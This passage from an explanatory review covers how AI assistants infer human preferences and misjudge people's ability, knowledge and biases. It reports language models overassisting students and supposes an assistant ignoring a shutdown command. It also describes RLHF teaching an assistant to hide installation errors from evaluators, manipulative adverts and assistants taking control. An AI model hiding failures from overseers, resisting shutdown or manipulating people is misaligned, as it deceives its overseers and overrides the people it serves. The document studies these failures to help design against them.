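- **Noisier:** the algorithm adds small random deviations to the demonstrated path.
- **Sparser:** it looks for a similar path that needs less joystick input. If ξ is the demonstrated path and g(U) is the path that commands U would produce, it minimizes ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁², where λ sets how much similarity to give up for less input.
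- **Steadier:** it does the same, but penalizes changes from one command to the next instead of the total input.

The robot adds these paths to the demonstrations, treats the combined set as the person's choice set and applies Bayes' rule as usual. In the coffee task, the invented paths spill more coffee than the person's own, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

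This inference is bolder than the propositions suggest. The propositions support using a small choice set because it leads to weak conclusions, but the algorithm works because it fills the set with worse options, which leads to a fairly strong conclusion. In effect, the algorithm assumes that the person did about as well as they could and would have gone further in the same direction if able.

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the algorithm in four environments on simulated people who had a range of β values and were handicapped in each environment. In one, the person steered a point around lava but could see only a short distance. In two others, they balanced a pole or landed a spacecraft but could change their input only at intervals. In the last, they guided three race cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. The algorithm recovered what the person wanted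 despite these handicaps. A robot that assumed people could do anything was more confident than one that used the true choice set, and robots that underestimated people were less confident, as Proposition 1 predicts.

Ten students then used a joystick to teach a seven-jointed robot arm three tasks, giving three to five demonstrations of each. In the first, they had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, but could not rotate the arm to get around it. In the second, they had to stack a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's movements. In the third, which involved a cup of coffee, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. Jonnavittula and Losey measured the error in the inferred reward function and the regret of the robot's resulting behaviour. Both were lower with their algorithm than with one that assumed people could demonstrate anything or one that considered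 only noisier alternatives. The students also preferred their algorithm (p < 0.01), and one called it the only method they would trust.

These are good results for people who cannot show what they mean. But the researchers made the desired behaviour impossible or very difficult in every task, so the study could not test what happens when the robot underestimates someone who can do the task. The method for inventing alternatives may also need retuning for each new environment.

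### When a larger choice set is safer

Freedman and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice, to err towards a large choice set. They simulated people crossing four grids with patches of lava, and drew the real and assumed choice sets at random. They sorted the errors by whether the assistant had added options, left some out or done both, and by whether the best option in either set was really open to the person. Negative regret means the error helped.

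| Assumed options, compared with the real ones | Best option open to the person? | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| Some added | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| Some missing, others added | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| Some added | No | Too low | 0.23 |
| Some missing, others added | No | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

Leaving options out made the assistant overconfident, which contradicts Proposition 1. One possible reason is that this assistant allowed for mistakes, although the simulated people never made any. Suppose two equally good routes keep a cup level, a third tips it over, and the person takes one of the level routes. At β = 1 and starting from even odds, an assistant that knows about all three routes is 67% sure that the person wants a level cup. One that overlooks the other level route is 73% sure. The second assistant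 overestimates the strength of the evidence because someone who wanted a level cup could just as well have taken the route it overlooked.

The first two rows of the table mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets of options turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if each swap is equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set, the average regret across both kinds of error is exactly zero. The small advantage of adding options is weak evidence for doing so, because individual results varied widely around it, with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 cases.

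The last row is the basis for a better argument. The highest regret there was 24.7, compared with no more than 1.7 in the two rows above it. In one example, the person could take only two paths, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The assistant didn't know about the worse path and thought the person could have taken several shorter paths with less lava, so it concluded that the person liked long paths through lava. A larger choice set would have included the worse path, so the person's choice would no longer have been the worst option in the set.

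The two recommendations are similar in that both make the person's actual choice look better by comparison. Jonnavittula and Losey leave out better options that the person may not have had, while Freedman and colleagues add worse options that the person may have avoided. The size of the choice set therefore matters less than which options are in it. The most dangerous options to include are those the person would have preferred but did not have.

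Low confidence is not enough to protect the person either. In another test, the simulated person took "goal" to mean the finish and considered only paths that ended there, so they walked through lava they could have avoided by not going to the finish. The assistant thought they had considered the safer path and rejected it. It was less confident than it should have been, but its regret was still 0.67.

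### When the person meant to do it

A method that makes allowances for people's limited abilities may fail to notice when they did something on purpose. Suppose a cup is too full and a skilled operator deliberately pours out half. The assistant assigns an 80% probability to the operator wanting to lose as little coffee as possible and 20% to the operator wanting to pour out half. The reward function for the second goal gives 1 for pouring out half, 0.5 for a quarter or three quarters, and 0 for none or all.

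With β = 5, an assistant that knows the operator could have poured out any amount becomes 78% sure that they meant to pour out half. An assistant that compares the action only with worse spills, of three quarters or everything, is only 24% sure, because the half-full cup looks like the best that a clumsy person could manage. The operator would have to repeat the action 12 times to convince the second assistant as much as one demonstration convinces the first.

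The problem is sharper in later work on people limited by their controls. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to ignore how a person moved and learn only how close each situation was to the end of the task. The robot could then make movements the person could not. A real robot arm trained this way finished a pick-up task in 12 seconds, while one that copied people's joystick movements took 100.

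In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, the demonstrator could not move diagonally and travelled along two edges of a grid. The robot learned to cut straight across. That is an improvement if the demonstrator had no choice, but someone might also take the longer route to avoid a wet floor. The robot's reward has no term for the route, so the robot would treat this preference as a limitation to overcome.

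### Taking over from people who could have managed

The assistant's estimate of a person's ability also affects whether it lets them keep trying. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models this decision for a parent watching a child struggle with a task. The parent loses c in time and frustration with each attempt. The child succeeding alone is worth v more than the parent doing the job. If the next attempt has a probability p of succeeding, waiting is worthwhile only if p × v is at least c. Each failure lowers the parent's estimate of p, and the parent takes over once it falls below c / v.

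If c is 1 and v is 20, the parent should take over when p is below 5%. Suppose the child's true chance is 10% per attempt, so a parent who knew this would never take over. One parent starts with an estimate of 1/5, or 20%, which falls to 1/6 after one failure, 1/7 after two and so on. This parent takes over after 16 straight failures, which happens 19% of the time. Another starts at 1/15, or just under 7%, and takes over after six, which happens 53% of the time. The lower estimate makes needless takeovers nearly three times as likely. If the child had almost no chance, the lower estimate would be the better mistake, because the second parent would waste less time waiting.

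Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds were putting on unfamiliar hockey gear. Parents took over more often on harder steps and when they rated their child less skilled, and less often after reading that dressing teaches life skills. But they rated their child's skill afterwards, so a parent who had just done most of the dressing may have given a lower rating for that reason.

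Language models also take over readily. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including the since-superseded GPT-5.2, as teachers of a simulated student, a smaller language model working through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. On each problem, the teacher saw the student's working 50 characters at a time and could intervene once. The teachers intervened 90% of the time, on average after seeing only 18% of the working. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone.

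When Teo and colleagues showed the teachers the complete working and told them whether the answer was right, the teachers intervened on fewer than 3% of the problems the student had solved. They evidently could leave a successful student alone, but without that information most acted as if the student would fail. The guess had some basis, since the student got only 43% of the problems right. But the teachers would have lost nothing by waiting, and they would have learned more about whether the student needed help.

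People given the same job on 30 of the brain teasers waited until about three quarters of the way through before intervening, while the models intervened about a quarter of the way through. On the six teasers that the student would have solved without help, people intervened 37% of the time and the models 72%. The models were also more likely to give away the full solution.

Needless help can leave people less able to do the task themselves. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report a randomized experiment with 585 people who had each solved at least one simple fraction problem unaided. About half then had an AI assistant for 11 more problems before the researchers removed it without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 71%, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone throughout (p = 0.019).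 The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The people who mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. They chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The gap is still a reason for an assistant to offer a hint first when it doubts someone's ability. Some people also prefer hints to complete help, as seven of 20 participants did in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025). Some participants warned that an expert would find a robot's early help annoying.

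Leaving people to struggle also has drawbacks, particularly when they can crash. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of practising in a driving simulator, with 30 people learning to race and 30 learning to park. Some practised alone, and some shared control with a system that supplied 80% of the steering and other inputs. The rest had a system that guided them towards situations where novices drove much better with help than without, and then eased off. In racing, this third group improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as the group with standard shared control. They improved less than the people who practised alone, but had about half as many collisions during practice.

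An assistant can also update its estimate of a person's ability as they learn. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone-racing coach that estimates skill from how quickly the learner passes each gate and adjusts its help to match. After about 40 minutes of training, its 11 learners had cut their unassisted lap times by 27.9% on average. The reduction was 11.3% with a coach that withdrew help on a fixed schedule, and 6.2% with a copilot that intervened only as much as needed to prevent failures. With only 11 people in each group, these differences were not statistically significant. Still, the copilot's result suggests that minimal intervention is not enough to help people learn if the assistant steps in before every mistake.

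Whether to take over also depends on how well the assistant would do the job. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, had 12 people move and stack blocks with a robot arm, partly in conditions that the robot had not trained on. People succeeded in 83% of trials on their own. When the robot took more control as its confidence about their intent rose, success fell to 44%, and when it always had half the control, success fell to 10%. When the robot also took account of how consistent its own planned movements were, success rose to 92%. Everyone did the unassisted trials first, so practice may have contributed to the 92%, but it cannot explain why the other two kinds of help lowered the success rate. None of the methods estimated the person's ability, and the two that lowered success relied too much on the robot's ability.

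## Misjudging what a person knows

Someone walks past café A and goes into café B. An assistant that orders their lunch has to work out which café they prefer, and their choice is evidence that they prefer B only if they knew A was open.

Suppose either café is equally likely to be their favourite. If they know A is open, they go to their favourite 90% of the time, and if they don't, they always go to B. If k is the probability that they knew, the probability that they prefer A, even though they went to B, is

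(1 − 0.9k) / (2 − k)

| Did they know A was open? | Probability that they prefer A |
|---|---|
| Certainly | 10% |
| Even odds | 37% |
| Certainly not | 50% |

An assistant that overestimates what a person knows mistakes ignorance for preference. If the person goes to B without knowing that A is open, an assistant that assumes they know still becomes 90% sure that they prefer B. It may then never mention A. The person will keep going to B, and after the second trip the assistant will be almost 99% sure.

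An assistant that allows for ignorance avoids this mistake, but it learns little about the person's preference by watching. If it starts with even odds that the person knows about A, and their knowledge doesn't change, the probability that they prefer A is 36% after two trips to B and 43% after ten. The probability rises because someone who knew about both cafés would probably have gone to A at least once in ten trips, which suggests that this person doesn't know about A. Telling them that A is open is much quicker, because their next choice will then shift the odds that they prefer A by a factor of nine.

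As with ability, underrating the person's knowledge is only as safe as the beliefs the assistant started with, because the assistant learns nothing from the person's choices. It looks safer when the assistant starts at 50% and stays there. Suppose instead that most people with similar tastes prefer A, so the assistant starts out 80% sure that this person does too. They know about both cafés and go to B. With a correct human model, the probability that they prefer A falls to 31%, and to 5% after a second trip. An assistant that assumes they don't know about A attributes both trips to ignorance, remains 80% sure and orders from A. In the same way, a chatbot that takes a pharmacist for a layperson could dismiss a sensible request, and an assistant could ignore a shutdown command because it thinks the person lacks the relevant facts.

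Underrating someone's knowledge can also make the assistant overconfident. Suppose it thinks the person has the names of the cafés mixed up. It then takes their walk to B as an attempt to reach A, and goes from even odds to 90% sure that they prefer A. If they had the names right, the assistant has drawn a strong conclusion in the wrong direction. Assuming that someone holds a particular false belief can reverse the evidence from their behaviour, rather than only weakening it as assuming that they lack a fact does.

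### Inferring beliefs and wishes together

An assistant can infer what a person believes and what they prefer at the same time, instead of deciding in advance what they know. Evans and colleagues do this by modeling people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule when they see something new, and who usually choose what seems best given those beliefs, but sometimes make mistakes. The algorithm considers many combinations of beliefs, preferences, rationality levels and susceptibility to temptation, and weighs each by how well it explains what the person did.

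A person's behavior often shows how their beliefs and preferences are linked without settling what either one is. In the closed noodle shop example, the person takes a long route past the shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. The route is evidence of a liking for noodles only if they believed the shop was open. They might also have taken it to avoid a tempting doughnut shop on the shorter route.

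Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that a story's character had accurate knowledge and had gone to the vegetarian café before, and rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of an odd route. In the second, 71 people saw a single trip without this information and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and their three most common explanations were also the algorithm's top three. The judges' explanations therefore seem to have depended on what they thought the character knew, although the earlier trips in the first experiment may also have contributed.

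In the third experiment, the character went to a doughnut shop twice and to the vegetarian café once, by the long route. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that they preferred the vegetarian café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so the human result is compatible with an even split. The experiments also don't show whether the algorithm finds out what people want, because the characters were fictional and its answers could only be compared with other people's opinions of them.

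A person's uncertainty can make their preferences easier to learn. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves this for yes-or-no decisions that trade off two kinds of mistake. Taking an umbrella when rain is certain reveals little about how much a person minds getting wet. If they take an umbrella when they think the chance of rain is 30%, getting wet must be at least 2.3 times as bad for them as carrying the umbrella needlessly. But this inference depends on knowing what they believed. If they had thought the chance was 80%, getting wet might be only a quarter as bad as carrying the umbrella needlessly.

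### False beliefs about how a machine responds

People can also be wrong about what their own actions will do. Reddy and colleagues estimate such beliefs by watching someone attempt tasks with known goals and finding the beliefs about the machine that would make the person's actions most sensible. They then use those beliefs to work out what the person is trying to do when the goal is unknown.

They tested this on a simulated person in a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled controls, so that the button for "left" might move the person down. A standard algorithm, which assumed the person knew what the buttons did, learned the wrong reward function. A second algorithm learned the person's beliefs about the buttons first, and then recovered an accurate reward function. A third tried to learn both at once, and did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

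For the first step, the assistant needs to see the person attempt several tasks. If it has seen only one, it can explain any action, even a mistake, by supposing that the person expected that action to lead straight to the target. It may then learn nothing about what the person really believes. Watching the same person pursue different goals narrows the possibilities, because one set of beliefs has to explain all of their attempts. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people are confused only about which action does what. This helped when the confusion was the same everywhere in the grid, but had mixed effects when it varied from place to place.

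Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as though they underestimated gravity. The algorithm inferred that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. In the assisted condition, the system estimated where the player expected each command to send the lander, then fired whichever thruster would take it there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

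This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that the players held false beliefs. Assistance cut the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander is probably easier to fly whatever the player believes about it. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. In that case, explaining the physics to them wouldn't help.

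The system also overrides the player, in a sense, by replacing their command with the one it estimates they would have given if they had understood the controls. If a skilled player fired the "wrong" thruster on purpose, the system would treat that choice as a mistake and correct it.

### Rating what one cannot see

People who rate an AI system's work often see only part of it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

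*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when RLHF treats such evaluators as if they had seen everything. In its main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator reads only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages so that a failed installation doesn't appear in it.

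Suppose an evaluator values installing the driver alone at 1, installing both packages at 11, a visible failure to install CUDA at −4, and a hidden failure at −5. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the assistant stopped after the driver or it failed and hid the error. An evaluator who considers these equally likely values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. That is better than the −4 they would give a log with a visible error, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. Showing the error would earn a higher score only if the evaluator were more than five-sixths sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. In general, if hiding a failure lowers its value by a further r, the threshold is 5 / (5 + r), so an evaluator who minds concealment itself less needs to be more suspicious.

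The fault lies in the training method, which treats the evaluator's rating of what they think happened as a rating of what really happened. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited data, and a log that depends only on what the assistant did and what resulted, RLHF favours whatever behaviour looks best to the evaluator on average. How good a behaviour looks is its true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) states that a worse behaviour can therefore look best only if the evaluator's error shifts in its favour by enough to make up for the lost value.

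Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF settles on behaviour that is not truly the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best to the evaluator, at least one of two things must occur. In *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator overestimates the assistant more than they would if it behaved in the best way, and this makes the assistant look better. In *overjustification*, the evaluator underestimates the assistant less than they would if it behaved in the best way, but achieving this reduces the real value of what the assistant does.

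They simulated both, using the CUDA example and a second one in which the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then add the library NumPy. By default, a successful NumPy installation is silent, but the assistant can choose to show a long, detailed log that the evaluator would prefer not to read. The table shows what the assistant learned when the algorithm assumed that the evaluator saw everything, and when the algorithm knew exactly what the evaluator believed.

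| Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Learned if the evaluator supposedly saw everything | Learned with the evaluator's beliefs modelled | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Try CUDA and hide errors | Try CUDA and hide errors | Try CUDA and show errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Try CUDA and show errors | Stop after the driver | Stop after the driver |
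| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Skip NumPy | Install NumPy quietly | Install NumPy quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Install NumPy with a long log | Install NumPy quietly | Install NumPy quietly |

Making evaluators more suspicious doesn't always help. In the second row, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, but the evaluator would take its silence as a sign that it was hiding something. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't. Installing NumPy quietly can't look better than skipping it, no matter how much the evaluator trusts the assistant, because a successful installation produces the same log as doing nothing and a failed one produces an error.

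### What modelling the evaluator's beliefs recovers

If an algorithm is given the evaluator's beliefs, it can match each rating to the behaviour the evaluator had in mind. This produced the best behaviour in three of the four simulations, while the standard method did so in none. But Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes, the one in the second row, to luck, because the ratings there were compatible with several reward functions, some of them unsafe.

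Ratings provide only averages over the cases an evaluator can't tell apart. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. A reward function that puts an enormous value on success with errors suppressed, and a correspondingly low value on success without, can therefore produce exactly the same ratings as the true one. An assistant that adopts it has a strong incentive to hide errors. In the NumPy example, the evaluator's beliefs and ratings together rule out such alternatives, leaving only one set of values, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

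Lang and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let G list the true value of each course of events, and let B be a matrix of the evaluator's beliefs, so that B × G gives the value they expect from each log. Adding another list D to G leaves the ratings unchanged if B × D = 0. The ratings therefore determine the person's values, again up to a constant, only if zero is the only such D that a reward function could produce. When that condition fails, more ratings of the same kind don't help. In one of their examples, some reward functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than assuming the evaluator saw everything.

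When the condition holds, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred values. That is reassuring for designers who slightly overestimate or underestimate what an evaluator knows. But the bound depends on the situation and can be loose, and the theorem doesn't cover the large errors that come from assuming someone read a file they never opened.

It is also unrealistic to write down a probability for everything an AI system might have done. Lang and Forré instead describe an evaluator's beliefs as a short list of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack. The evaluator's rating is the sum of the features they think are present, each multiplied by how much they like it.

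In a simplified version of one of their examples, an evaluator values valid code at 3 and takes off 2 if it has a vulnerability. The assistant knows the value of valid code but not the penalty. The evaluator misses a vulnerability and rates the code 3. An assistant that assumes the evaluator noticed it concludes that vulnerabilities don't matter to them. An assistant that knows the evaluator missed it learns nothing about vulnerabilities from this rating, and could still guess wrongly that the evaluator likes them. But if the evaluator also notices a vulnerability in other code and rates that code 1, the second assistant can work out that the penalty is 2. The first assistant now has ratings of 3 and 1 for what it considers the same thing. If it treats the difference as noise and takes the average, it will put the penalty at 1.

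The assistant can also make the opposite mistake. The code may be an exercise for security students, and the evaluator may have seen the vulnerability and wanted it there. An assistant that assumes they missed it will disregard their approval and may ruin the exercise by removing the vulnerability.

Lang and Forré prove that the true values can be recovered if the evaluator's beliefs across all the rated examples are varied enough to account for every combination of features that can occur. An evaluator may therefore misjudge some examples, but they must notice each kind of flaw that matters in at least one example. Designers can also use a broader model of the evaluator's beliefs than the true one, as long as it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows and the ratings still single out one set of values. Broader models are less likely to meet the second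 condition because they may leave more possibilities open.

To build such a model, Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model's internal representations as the list of features. A second version of the language model would stand in for the evaluator. It would either be prompted to think like one or come from an earlier, less capable stage of training. They have not tested the idea, and they note that a prompt may change a language model's output without changing how it represents the example internally. An earlier version may also have different blind spots from a person's. For example, it might spot a subtle coding error that most evaluators miss but fail to understand a joke that all of them get.

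### People who don't yet know what they want

The people in these models lack facts about the world but know their own values. Assistance games also assume that people know their own values, which Stuart Armstrong challenges in *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*. In his example, an AI system asks someone what they really want. They answer "money", and when it asks whether they are sure, they say yes. If the system assumes that people know their own values, it accepts this answer and tries to make as much money as possible.

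Armstrong thinks it is more accurate to say that people have a collection of partial models, with clear preferences inside each. These models work in familiar situations, and a stated preference simplifies whichever model the person has in mind at the time. Their full values still have to be put together. An assistant built on this view would keep asking questions and would look for cases where money is separated from the things people associate with it. For example, it might ask whether someone would still want money if they couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised them.

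The usual assumption is harmless in many circumstances, as Armstrong accepts, and it lets designers build useful systems. Someone choosing between two similar jobs can safely tell an assistant that they want the better-paid one, because a bit more money usually brings more of what they want it for. The assumption causes trouble when an assistant pursues the stated goal so far that further progress no longer brings the person more of what they wanted it for. A test in ordinary conditions would probably not reveal this problem.

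Asking the same question again doesn't help much, for the same reason that the second trip to café B didn't. If the person hasn't considered the cases where money is useless, "yes, I'm sure" repeats the simplification in their first answer. Suppose an assistant starts with even odds that the person wants only money, treats the two answers as independent, and thinks each is nine times as likely from someone who does as from someone who doesn't. It will become almost 99% sure without having learned anything about those cases.

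An assistance game can allow for the fact that even people who know exactly what they want give short answers. This would keep the assistant from taking the word "money" too literally, which could be seen as its real mistake, and would prevent the disaster in the example. But the assistant would still expect the person to have a complete answer in mind that enough questions would bring out. If the person has no such answer, the questions may influence what they end up wanting, and the assistant would record the result as something they had known all along.

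An assistant can also underestimate how well people know what they want. Someone who has thought for months about leaving a well-paid job to look after a parent may already have considered every hypothetical the assistant could raise. If the assistant treats their decision as an incomplete expression of their values and fills in the rest itself, it may overrule a well-informed preference. Armstrong concedes that the attempt to put someone's values together may fail. A failure would do less harm if the assistant showed the person its conclusion before acting on it.

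## Systematic biases

The effects of random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations, but a bias pushes a person's choices the same way each time. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan) includes a simulated person who crosses a frozen lake that has holes in the ice and two prizes, one near and one far. This person plans only a few steps ahead, so they head for the near prize without considering the far one. An assistant that assumes they are rational apart from random mistakes will conclude that the far prize can't be worth much more to them than the near one.

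Suppose the near prize is worth 1 to the person and the far one is worth 4. The assistant knows the value of the near prize, and starts with even odds that the far one is worth 4 or nothing. The person goes to the near prize every time. Ignoring the effort of walking, the probability the assistant gives to the truth depends on its human model:

| Human model | After one trip | After five | After ten |
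|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, β̂ = 1 | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Noisily rational, β̂ = 0.2 | 39% | 10% | 1% |
| Random, β̂ = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Short-sighted (correct) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Lowering β̂ from 1 to 0.2 delays the wrong conclusion but doesn't prevent it. Only β̂ = 0 prevents it, and an assistant with β̂ = 0 never learns anything from anyone. The correct model also leaves the odds even here, because a short-sighted person would take the near prize whichever prize they preferred. But an assistant with that model can still learn from other behaviour, such as which prize the person picks when both are close by.

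### Altering the planning equation

Chan and colleagues worked with simulated people because researchers can't give a real person a chosen bias, and have no independent way to check what a real person wants. They started from the Bellman equation, the standard equation for planning, which gives the value V of a situation s as

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

For each action a, a rational person averages over the situations s′ that might come next, adding the immediate reward to the value of what follows. They then take the action with the highest average. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Changing one part of the equation at a time produced eight kinds of irrational people:

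| Part of the equation | How the simulated people differ |
|---|---|
| Taking the best action | They choose noisily |
| Probabilities | They misjudge how much control they have, or are too optimistic or pessimistic |
| Rewards | They weigh losses and gains differently, and large amounts count for less than they should |
| Adding up rewards | They care about the most intense moment, not the total |
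| Discounting | They plan only a few steps ahead, discount the future too steeply, or discount it hyperbolically |

A hyperbolic discounter might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

Chan and colleagues first gave the assistant the correct model of each person and had it infer the person's reward function from up to 30 moves in small, randomly generated worlds. For seven of the eight kinds of bias, all except distorted rewards, the assistant could learn more from a person with the right strength of bias than from a perfectly rational one.

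The frozen lake shows how this can happen. Suppose the assistant knows that the far prize is worth 4 to the person and wants to find out whether the near one is worth 1 or nothing. A rational person goes to the far prize in both cases, but a short-sighted person goes to the near prize only if it is worth 1, so the assistant can learn its value from the short-sighted person's choice.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation, where a driver merged between two cars and the assistant had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the assistant learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behavior removed about half of the assistant's uncertainty.

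This result describes the best case. Bias made people less informative at many strengths, especially extreme ones, and the assistant had to know the bias to benefit from it. Even plain noise can be informative. If θ is positive, a rational person always takes an option worth θ over one worth nothing, however large θ is. A noisily rational person takes it more often the larger θ is, so an assistant can infer θ from enough choices, but only if it knows β.

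When the assistant instead treated biased people as noisily rational, with a high β̂ of 10, it could do worse than if it had set β̂ to 0, which means ignoring their behaviour and keeping its starting beliefs. This does not show that a moderately low β̂ would be safe, and adjusting β̂ didn't help with the optimists and pessimists that Ghosal and colleagues simulated.

Chan and colleagues found that a rough model of the person's actual bias often worked much better than a model that treated the person's mistakes as random noise. This held when the assistant knew the kind of bias but not its strength, and when it confused planning only a few steps ahead with discounting the future too steeply, the two simplest forms of short-sightedness.

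### The same behaviour from different wishes

To use a model of a bias, the assistant has to know which bias the person has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. An assistant that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

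More observation will not necessarily correct such a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. Very different pairs can produce the same trip across the lake:

| What the person wants | How they plan | What they do |
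|---|---|---|
| The far prize | Only a few steps ahead | Go to the near prize |
| The near prize | Perfectly | Go to the near prize |
| Anything but the near prize | Perfectly, but aiming for the worst outcome | Go to the near prize |
| Nothing | Not at all; this is just what they do | Go to the near prize |

If both prizes were close to the person, the short-sighted planner would take the one they prefer, so the assistant could distinguish them from the person who prefers the prize that was originally nearer. But it could never distinguish that second person from someone who has exactly the opposite preferences and always aims for the outcome they like least, because the two reversals cancel out.

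Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless. This is true even if the assistant can predict exactly what a person would do in every situation, so it cannot tell from behaviour alone whether it is overestimating or underestimating the person's rationality. Whatever the assistant does next, some compatible reward function would make its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

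Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not reliably distinguish their wishes from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

An account in which the person wants nothing is simpler still. Any pair of wants and planning that reproduces the person's behaviour must contain at least as much information as the behaviour itself, and this pair contains hardly anything more. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account has to be longer. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and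 a full account of their planning would have to include the size of each effect. Even if Armstrong and Mindermann are wrong about length, simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

A better reply is that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope a few will be enough for an assistant to learn the rest from data.

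It may also help to know how a person reached a decision. In another of their examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. These wishes are opposites, but her reasoning would reveal which one she has. To follow that reasoning, though, the assistant would need to know which of her brain states represent the cards and which represent Bob's confidence.

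The choice of explanation also affects whether an assistant counts manipulation as help. Suppose someone left alone gets outcomes worth 10 to them. An assistant could instead use manipulative adverts to make them crave something easy to supply. The outcome would be worth 1,000 if the craving counts as a real wish and 5 if it does not. If the assistant gives a 1% chance to the view that people are rational even when manipulated, the expected value of the adverts is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5, or about 15. This is more than 10, so the assistant runs them.

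If an assistant thinks that a person chooses irrationally when left alone, it can expect to gain by taking control and making them act as a rational person with their wishes would. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formal framework does not yet include a notion of self-determination that would count against this.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, adding just enough assumptions to get around the impossibility result. They assumed that people plan the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that researchers know the person's reward function for some tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

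The experiments used 12 simulated people in 14-by-14 grids: one who planned perfectly, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each of these six. A neural network learned to imitate how a person turns a reward function into behaviour, and the assistant then worked backwards through the network to infer the reward function from behaviour. The table shows the average share of the possible reward the assistant obtained by acting on its inference.

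| Method | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 tasks with known reward functions | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

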